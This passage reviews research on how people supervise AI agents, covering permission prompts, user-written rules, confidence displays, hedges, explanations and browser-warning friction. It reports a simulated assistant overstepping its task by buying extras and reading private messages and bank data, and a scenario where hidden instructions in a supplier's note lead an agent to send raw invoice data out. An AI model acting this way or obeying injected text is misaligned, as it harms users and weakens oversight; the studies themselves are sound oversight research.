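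People are therefore probably more reliable when they report which requests worry them than when they report how closely they read. A developer who promises never to grant root access may well refuse a prompt that plainly asks for it. The promise is less useful when a script or an unfamiliar role would grant the same access, because the developer first has to recognise what the agent is asking for.

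## A comparison of three ways to ask users for permission

Developers can try to read the command in a permission prompt, but people who use an agent to sort email or book a trip usually can't, so the request has to make sense without technical knowledge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking for permission on 113 people from outside the software industry. People who wrote their own rules in advance stopped the least overreach.

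*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. With the commercial agents, users often have to choose between approving one action after another and trusting an automated check they can't inspect. A rule such as "never delete anything" would let users avoid both, if they are willing to write it.

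### One simulated day

Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026, paid them $10 each and registered the planned analysis before collecting the data. Participants supervised a fictional assistant through a scripted day of tidying an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing some travel plans. The session took about 11 minutes.

The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had requested. Two of these come close to permission-expanding advice, because the assistant tried to read the user's bank transactions and private messages, which no task required. The assistant had no real accounts to open, so nobody's access changed.

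One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model sorted the actions beforehand. Eight actions ran without a prompt, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.

The 35 participants in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

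All three groups saw the same short descriptions, such as "Read your private messages", with the data, recipient or amount involved. The prompts had buttons to allow or deny the action and didn't recommend either. The experiment therefore measures how people answer a neutral request. An assistant that argued for its request might get more approvals.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules |
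|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions carried out, per person | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the screened group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

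Yan predicted that rules would save time compared with approving everything, and would match people's earlier preferences better than the model's screening. The data supported neither prediction. The rules group spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing rules. On a second day, without having to write the rules again, they might save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything, but at the same rates they would let through 1.4 more overreach actions.

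People who were asked to approve each action did fairly well. They refused only about 6% of the necessary actions, and their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had nothing to do except supervise, and they could understand every request.

The screened group caught no more overreach than the group that approved everything, even though seven of the screened group's ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the other group. This suggests that too many harmless prompts aren't the main cause of low catch rates, and that removing them won't by itself make people refuse the bad ones. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day.

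Refusing all ten of the actions that the model held back would have stopped every case of overreach, but the assistant would also have failed to book the airport ride, bin a promotional email and delete a duplicate itinerary. Asking people for permission let nearly all of those three actions go ahead, but also let through more than three of the seven cases of overreach.

### Most rules said "ask"

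The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories. Each person faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total, and the table shows what happened to those actions.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the user approved | 66, after the user refused |
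| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the overreaching actions that went ahead, about 90% did so because a person had just approved them. Overly generous "allow" rules accounted for only 15 actions. An "ask" rule, the middle option between "allow" and "never", is less cautious than it looks because it only postpones the decision until the prompt appears.

The categories partly explain why participants chose "ask". A rule against spending money would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was a sensible answer. This doesn't explain the choices about private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". However, participants wrote their rules before they saw the day's actions, and a real assistant might well need to read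 a message sometimes.

Before the simulation, everyone answered two sample questions in each category, such as whether the assistant should read financial accounts that they hadn't asked it to open. Even people with a clear view were often reluctant to make it a rule. In 22 cases, a member of the rules group gave the same firm answer to both questions, either "do it automatically" or "never", but they then set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in 10.

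Their earlier answers didn't reliably predict what they approved later, either. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to a sample question later saw a prompt for the corresponding overreach action. They approved it in 24 of those cases, or 43%. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the particular request, and the experiment can't distinguish them from people who approved it without considering it.

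### What people agreed to

The next table includes the share of prompts that participants approved for each of the seven actions.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
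| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The airport call is a problem for the measure because approving it is hardly a failure of judgement. Nobody had asked for the call, but users are entitled to accept a helpful extra, and many travellers would be glad of it. Without the call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the order of the three groups doesn't depend on it.

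The requests to read data are more troubling. People can tell roughly what a $12 insurance policy will cost, but they have a much harder time foreseeing the possible consequences of letting an agent read years of private messages. In the group that approved everything, people accepted both data requests exactly as often as the insurance. The plain wording made clear what the assistant would read but not what it might do with the information.

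All three groups rated their sense of control highly, with no reliable differences between them, although the rules stopped less overreach. Their ratings were also similar for effort, how well they understood their decisions and willingness to use such a system.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The approval rates in the last table are not a fair test of the three designs. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven requests, while members of the rules group saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. The ten people who ruled out access to private information never saw the prompt about messages. The 23 who saw it had chosen not to rule out that access, so they might have been more willing than average to approve it under any design.

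Counting everyone avoids this problem. In the rules group, the assistant read private messages for 19 of 35 people (54%), including two who had allowed it in advance. It did so for 35% of those who approved everything and 43% of the screened group. Across all seven actions, the figures are 60%, 40% and 46%, in the same order. Selection therefore exaggerates the difference between the groups but doesn't account for all of it.

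Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so we don't know why the rules group approved so much. One guess is that people who had asked to be consulted may have taken the prompt as a sign that their rule was working, and relaxed. The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided and how much each decision covered, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

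Recruitment was also uneven. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. Among the original participants, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, but that estimate relies on 16 people in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each design, such a small group would rarely occur by chance. More people may have quit when the session began with writing rules, in which case those who stayed could have been unusually cooperative.

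Participants also had nothing at stake, and the scripted day lasted only a few minutes. Over months, they might revise a rule after a bad surprise or stop reading the prompts. The model that screened actions for the second group had flagged every case of overreach. A model that missed some cases would have let those actions run without asking anyone.

### What the prompt shows

Yan kept the descriptions constant, but Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied them in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to test what happens when people see more than a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews agents in commercial use and finds that most of their approval prompts show only such a command.

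In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

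The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Everyone judged 12 requests, six of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
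| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last screen showed the user's instruction at the top and, just above the buttons, a note that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen didn't label this a violation. In the billing example, a similar screen could show the request to "see the bill" next to a list of everything else an Owner can do.

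Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement between the last two screens was 7.9 points, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance. They found no improvement when the violation depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests on each screen.

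The best screen might be less appealing at work, where harmful requests are rarer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the short description with that screen would stop about three more harmful requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more sound ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. That would be worthwhile for requests to control a company's cloud account but not for routine file edits, which is a reason to reserve detailed prompts for requests with serious consequences.

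People who rely on a consequence statement are also trusting the software that produces it, which detected 89% of violations in a separate test. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong or leaves something out, and the automation bias experiments suggest that many wouldn't.

### When to interrupt

Frequent prompts are tiresome, but a mistake that nobody notices until the end can ruin a long task. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause for the user, based on the agent's error rate and the time needed to check and redo its work.

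They tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants finished in 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end. Intermediate checks shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late, and 39 participants preferred them.

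These results concern efficiency, and every mistake in the experiment could be fixed by going back and redoing the steps. Going back can't undo the harm if somebody has already misused new access, so a system needs to ask users before it changes access, even if this saves little time.

People can miss a problem even when an alert interrupts them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 25.0% of participants who got an interrupting alert noticed something wrong with a compromised agent, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only a fixed notice.

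### Narrower rules, written later

Yan's participants had to write broad rules before seeing any requests. People seem more willing to make permanent decisions when they are considering a specific case. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), about 200 people considered hypothetical requests for particular pieces of data, such as an address needed for a delivery. On average, they chose "always share" for 33.8% of the requests and "never share" for 10.7%, so about 45% of their answers were permanent, compared with only 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment.

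However, most of these commitments widened access. The study included some data that the tasks didn't need, and only 3% of participants shared none of it. A design that encourages firm decisions could therefore leave more unnecessary permissions in place than one that keeps asking.

Another approach is to limit how much each decision covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, which lets a user who grants lasting permission choose its scope, such as one file, its folder or the whole project. ConLeash asks again if the agent goes beyond that scope. In a test, 16 participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with an ordinary prompt, whose "Always Allow" button covered everything the tool could do.

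The narrower scopes limit the damage from a careless approval. An agent with permission to edit one project would have to ask before deleting a folder in another, whereas the ordinary button would let it delete the folder without asking. But the new prompt helps only if the user refuses it, and Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent to them. The test was also small, and the system's developers ran it.

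Yan suggests that an assistant could learn from repeated decisions and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular person. Users would not have to foresee every case, but a habit of careless clicking could become a standing permission.

Even a firm rule in plain language needs software to work out which actions it covers. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that its participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Yan sorted the experiment's 18 actions into categories in advance, and separately tested whether an AI model could sort 120 software tools from their descriptions. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11%, but would have meant more prompts.

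## Experiments on the wording of advice and displays of confidence

The prompts in Yan's experiment contained no advice on whether to allow an action. A chatbot that recommends a role usually argues for it and can also display how likely the recommendation is to be right. An administrator could then quickly accept the reliable recommendations and spend more time on the doubtful ones.

This works only if the confidence figures are reliable. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about cloud roles and gets 77 right. An administrator checks every answer whose confidence is below 70% and accepts the rest without checking them. The table compares three displays of confidence.

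| Confidence displayed | Answers checked | Wrong answers checked | Wrong answers accepted unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers (3 wrong), 50% on the other 40 (20 wrong) | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| 95% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 77% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The varied display helps because checking 40 answers exposes 20 of the 23 errors. A constant 95% misleads the administrator because wrong answers look as safe as right ones. A constant 77% is perfectly calibrated but no more useful, since it doesn't help the administrator choose which answers to check.

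Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, therefore measure calibration and discrimination separately. For calibration, they group answers by confidence and calculate

calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

In the example, this is 18 percentage points for the constant 95% display and zero for the other two. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the varied display scores 0.80 and both constant displays score 0.5, which is no better than guessing at random.

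Published scores for language models on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). With scores this low, a model would have to withhold more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence falls less than their accuracy as questions get harder. Models also report more confidence in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models rated their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions, so the ratings should have totaled 100%. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the model had. An administrator may therefore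 get a higher figure by asking how sure a chatbot is about the Owner role it has just recommended than by proposing the role and asking for its opinion.

### Confidence as a number, a bar or a colour

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 online workers guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. After each guess, they chose between their own answer and a model's prediction. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

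Participants who saw the model's confidence figures chose its prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it less often when confidence was below 60%. Those who didn't see the figures relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But the figures didn't make final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so when they rejected a doubtful prediction, their own guess was no better. An administrator who can look up Azure's roles has a better alternative than guessing.

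The confidence figures an AI system displays can also be wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI system. The system was right 70% of the time in every group, and only the average confidence it displayed differed.

| Average confidence displayed | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
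|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

With the inflated figures, participants followed more wrong advice, and only 26% of them noticed that the system was overconfident.

Li and colleagues then told another 126 people whether the figures were too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback after each practice question. Of those shown inflated figures, 74% now recognised that they were too high. As a group, they followed less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice, so they were no more accurate overall. Such feedback would also be hard to provide for advice about roles, because a role with excessive permissions appears to work.

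A single uncertainty score may be too crude for a long answer in which some claims are more doubtful than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a single score with a red bar, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded a darker red the more uncertain they were. The table includes the share of answers that participants accepted.

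| Display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

The difference in the last column is a simple measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It would be 100 if they accepted every right answer and no wrong ones, and zero if they accepted both equally often. No display clearly improved it. The shaded words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six points, perhaps because people took the unshaded words as confirmed. The single score did worst on this measure, but the variation between displays wasn't statistically significant.

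Participants also seem to have relied on the scores for each step instead of checking the answers themselves. Those who saw the scores searched the web less and clicked on the answer's links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty figures. A chatbot that scored each step of its advice about a role could likewise discourage an administrator from opening the documentation.

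Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept overconfident scores in the experiment because real models produce them. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how people respond to scores they might have seen from that model, but not of how they would respond to accurate scores.

### "I'm not sure" and "I am certain"

Chatbots more often express confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase.

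| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore come from only four people, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large to be due to chance. Wording affects acceptance, but these figures don't distinguish between accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones.

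A 2024 experiment, on which Villavicencio and colleagues modelled theirs, measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. It added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to some of an AI search engine's answers to medical questions. Participants who saw these phrases accepted 56% of wrong answers without the phrase and 48% with it, and 92% of right answers without it and 89% with it. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 64% for participants who saw only unhedged AI answers. The phrases thus helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, although people who had no AI answers did about as well, at 74%. Impersonal phrases, such as "there is uncertainty, but", had a weaker effect on overall accuracy.

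The hedges may have worked partly because they led people to look for information elsewhere. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" reported searching the web more often when an answer included the phrase than when it was unhedged. A hedge in a permission prompt would probably help less if the prompt gave the operator nothing else to consult.

Most chatbot answers contain no such hedge, and without one people are poor at judging which answers are right. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but the participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, because the models' ordinary explanations didn't convey which answers were doubtful.

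Steyvers and colleagues then had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave their own answers to multiple-choice questions, but these didn't become more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

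An operator who doubts a request can refuse it without knowing the right role. Better estimates might therefore help more with permissions than with quiz questions, although refusing would still delay the colleague who needs to see the bill.

Longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. A chatbot could therefore seem more reliable if it justifies the Owner role in three paragraphs rather than one sentence, even if the extra text has no bearing on how much access the colleague needs.

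### What a confidence figure means for a permission

Suppose a colleague needs to see the bill, and a chatbot recommends giving them the Owner role "with 98% confidence". The figure could be the chance that the role will let them see the bill, or the chance that it gives no more access than the task needs. These chances can be very different, so the figure is ambiguous in a way it wouldn't be for a medical question, where an answer is simply right or wrong.

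They can even pull in opposite directions. An Owner can do everything a Billing Reader can, so whenever Billing Reader is enough, Owner is enough too. In symbols,

P(Owner works) ≥ P(Billing Reader works).

But if Billing Reader is enough, then Owner is broader than necessary, so

P(Owner is no broader than needed) ≤ 1 − P(Billing Reader works).

If Billing Reader has a 95% chance of working, Owner has at least a 95% chance of working but at most a 5% chance of being no broader than needed. A chatbot that showed only the chance of success would therefore never rank Owner below Billing Reader. Even if its figures were perfectly calibrated, they could lead administrators to grant too much access.

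Estimates of the chance of success are also easier to calibrate, because a company soon learns when a role doesn't work. An expert would have to review a sample of grants to find out how often the chatbot was right about which role was narrowest.

No published study appears to have tested whether displaying an AI system's confidence changes what access people grant. In the closest work, Groschupp and colleagues examined a model that decides phone permissions only when its confidence is above a threshold. A higher threshold can improve accuracy but leaves more decisions to the user. In one setting, the model never allowed access that the user would have denied, but in 30% of its decisions it denied access that the user would have allowed. The experiments that displayed confidence used medical questions, photographs and incomes, so they are only indirect evidence about permissions.

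### Instructions, lists and questions

A chatbot can phrase its recommendation as an instruction ("assign the Owner role") or as a suggestion ("you could assign the Owner role"). There is little direct evidence on how this choice affects decisions about permissions. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that people relied on 68% of answers that began with "I would answer it's", compared with 96% for "I am certain it's". A softer phrase might lower acceptance, but using it for every recommendation wouldn't help people identify the bad ones. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference.

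A chatbot could also offer several roles instead of one. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a paper on developers' attitudes to security, recommends that coding assistants show alternatives where misplaced trust would be most harmful, because a single best suggestion makes routine and security-sensitive code look equally safe. This recommendation is untested.

The experimental evidence on showing people more than one AI answer is discouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people an AI model's top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose substantially on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors repeated far more of GPT-4's mistakes when they saw a ranked list of five diagnoses than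 when they saw a single diagnosis.

Lists may work better for roles than for diagnoses, because a list can order roles by how much access they give. An administrator who sees Billing Reader listed above Owner, with the extra powers each one gives, can compare them without already knowing which is right. *Options, Not Clicks* offered something similar by letting users choose how much a permission would cover. But a list helps only if it includes a narrow enough role.

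Advice can also take the form of a question. In an experiment with 210 people, participants recognised logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions than when it gave ordinary explanations or no help. Because the result concerns flawed statements, some of the gain could have come from people becoming more suspicious in general. An AI system advising on a role might usefully ask, "Does she need to change anything, or only see the bill?" The administrator can probably answer that without knowing Azure's roles. A vague "Are you sure?" would be less useful because it doesn't identify anything to check.

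### Explanations and arguments on both sides

Explanations often make AI advice more convincing without helping people spot the weak reasoning behind bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident when they saw an AI's explanation after its answer, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. Explaining the system's doubts instead of its verdict may not solve the problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared the two approaches with about 200 people and found that neither changed participants' confidence in their decisions, even when the advice was wrong.

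*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether arguments on both sides work better. The 125 participants, who had all finished high school, each judged an AI model's answers to eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement, and most couldn't solve the problems themselves.

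| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, because participants who saw the model's full reasoning had the same overall accuracy (60.4%) as those who saw both sides, and almost the same difference between how often they accepted right and wrong answers. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers, while those who saw both sides rejected more wrong ones.

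For broad permissions, refusing more wrong answers is usually the better result. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. A model must also recognise the weakness in its own advice to argue against it usefully, as in "This role will open the billing page, but it also lets her delete servers". A generic caveat such as "this role may not suit every organisation" would not be useful.

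Choosing a design by participants' ratings would have led to a worse one. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the arguments on both sides helpful in 72%, but they accepted the largest number of wrong answers after reading the one-sided argument.

Explanations may work better if they cite specific evidence that people can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited details from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. An explanation of a role could quote the request for read-only access next to the line in the role's definition that allows changes.

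### Stating the consequence

The approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested come closest to a real permission decision, although none of them displayed a confidence figure.

The warning in the city experiment only made people cautious, but the screen with the consequence statement also helped them tell sound requests from harmful ones. The difference between the approval rates for sound and harmful requests was 37 points with a short description and 62 points with this screen, mostly because the screen gave people more facts. People who saw the screen also answered 82% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 57% with the short description, and their confidence in their decisions was better calibrated. However, the screen was more demanding to use, with an average workload rating of 43, compared with 27 for the short description.

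A request to assign the Owner role to someone who only needs to see a bill resembles what Hossain and colleagues call a local violation, a problem that is evident from the request itself and doesn't depend on earlier steps. People who saw the consequence statement approved 7 of 40 harmful requests of this kind, while those who saw the same facts as a log approved 10 of 40. The difference is too small to show that the statement works better than a log for such requests.

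A statement such as "this role can delete every database" has a practical advantage over a confidence figure because software can produce it from the cloud service's definition of the role, without relying on a model's estimate of its own accuracy. An administrator who knows that the colleague only needs to read a bill could see that the role is too broad. The statement would help less if the administrator didn't know what the task required, or if such statements appeared so often that people stopped reading them.

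## Friction before approval: warnings, login checks and forced deliberation

A statement of what a role allows helps only if the administrator stops to read it. Designers often try to make people stop by adding friction, which is any extra step, delay or effort required before accepting a recommendation. Friction can be a warning page, a code to copy, or a rule that operators must give their own answer before they see the advice. Most of the evidence on friction predates AI agents, and the largest studies are of web browsers.

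### Browser warnings that people heeded

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested whether people ignore computer warnings, as many security experts once assumed. They used data on 25 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it. They measured click-through, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

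| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may trick people into revealing passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The connection may not be private | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, so nearly everyone who saw one should have turned back. Between 77% and 93% did, depending on the browser and the warning. That is effectively a catch rate, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

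However, the browser had identified the site as dangerous and told the user to leave, whereas a permission prompt requires the user to judge the request. The browser figures therefore show that people will often follow good advice to refuse, not that they can spot a bad request themselves. A cloud service could warn as bluntly about the Owner role only if it could detect that the colleague just needed to see a bill.

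Connection warnings are harder to interpret. They appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. Somebody may be intercepting the traffic, but the cause is probably more often a mistake by the site's owner. The browser usually can't tell which. Because continuing can be sensible, the click-through rate for these warnings includes both good and bad decisions, as does the approval rate for permission prompts.

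Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, up to 100% for one connection warning. Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the difference to the laboratory setting. In one study they review, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The setting could also affect Anthropic's test, but a difference of 17 percentage points wouldn't make the testers' catch rate good.

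Technical skill didn't seem to make people more careful. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux use as a sign of technical skill, but didn't check this assumption. Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% of those on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of connection warnings. Of the users who continued to the site despite a warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds. An administrator in a similar hurry is unlikely to follow a link to Azure's documentation, so the prompt itself needs to include the important facts about the role.

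### Why click-through differed between designs

Chrome users clicked through connection warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt doubted that this was due to Chrome requiring one click to continue and Firefox three, because Chrome users also clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often, even though those took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised test in which some Chrome users saw a copy of Firefox's connection warning. Of those users, 56.1% clicked through, compared with 67.9% of those who saw Chrome's own warning. That difference accounts for 12 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers' click-through rates. The copy left out Firefox's final dialog box, which the researchers estimated might account for another eight points.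 The design of the warning therefore explained between a third and a half of the gap.

The copied warning required two clicks, and 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. About 15% of the people who reached Firefox's final dialog box, which contained technical details about the fault, turned back. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see a warning, and that another click is unlikely to change their minds. Adding an "Are you sure?" button to a permission prompt would probably achieve little for the same reason.

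Pictures also made little difference. When the researchers added an image of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's own warning, click-through changed by no more than 1.4 percentage points.

A more forceful layout worked much better. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a warning that Google researchers designed for Chrome. The button for leaving the site was bright blue, and the option to continue was a plain grey link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The share of warnings that people heeded rose from 30.9% to 58.3%. New wording in the old layout raised it only to 32.1%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. After Google released the design to all Chrome users, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

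People didn't understand the new warning much better than the old one. In a survey, the researchers asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. With the new wording, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% with the old wording.

The layout persuaded people to refuse without helping them judge the risk. That is reasonable for a browser, because leaving a suspicious site is usually the safe choice. A permission prompt with a bright "Deny" button and a hidden "Allow" link would probably raise the catch rate too, but it would also raise the false-refusal rate. Since most permission requests are sound, developers might soon learn where the link was, or switch the prompts off.

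### How long a decision should last

Click-through rates also depended on how long the browser stored a decision. When a user chose to continue, Firefox by default stored the exception permanently, while Chrome at that time showed the warning again on later visits. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who leaves one suspect site after a warning and continues to another nine times. If the browser shows the warning every time, the user clicks through nine of ten warnings, or 90%. If it stores the first exception, the user clicks through one of two, or 50%, even though the user behaves the same way in both cases.

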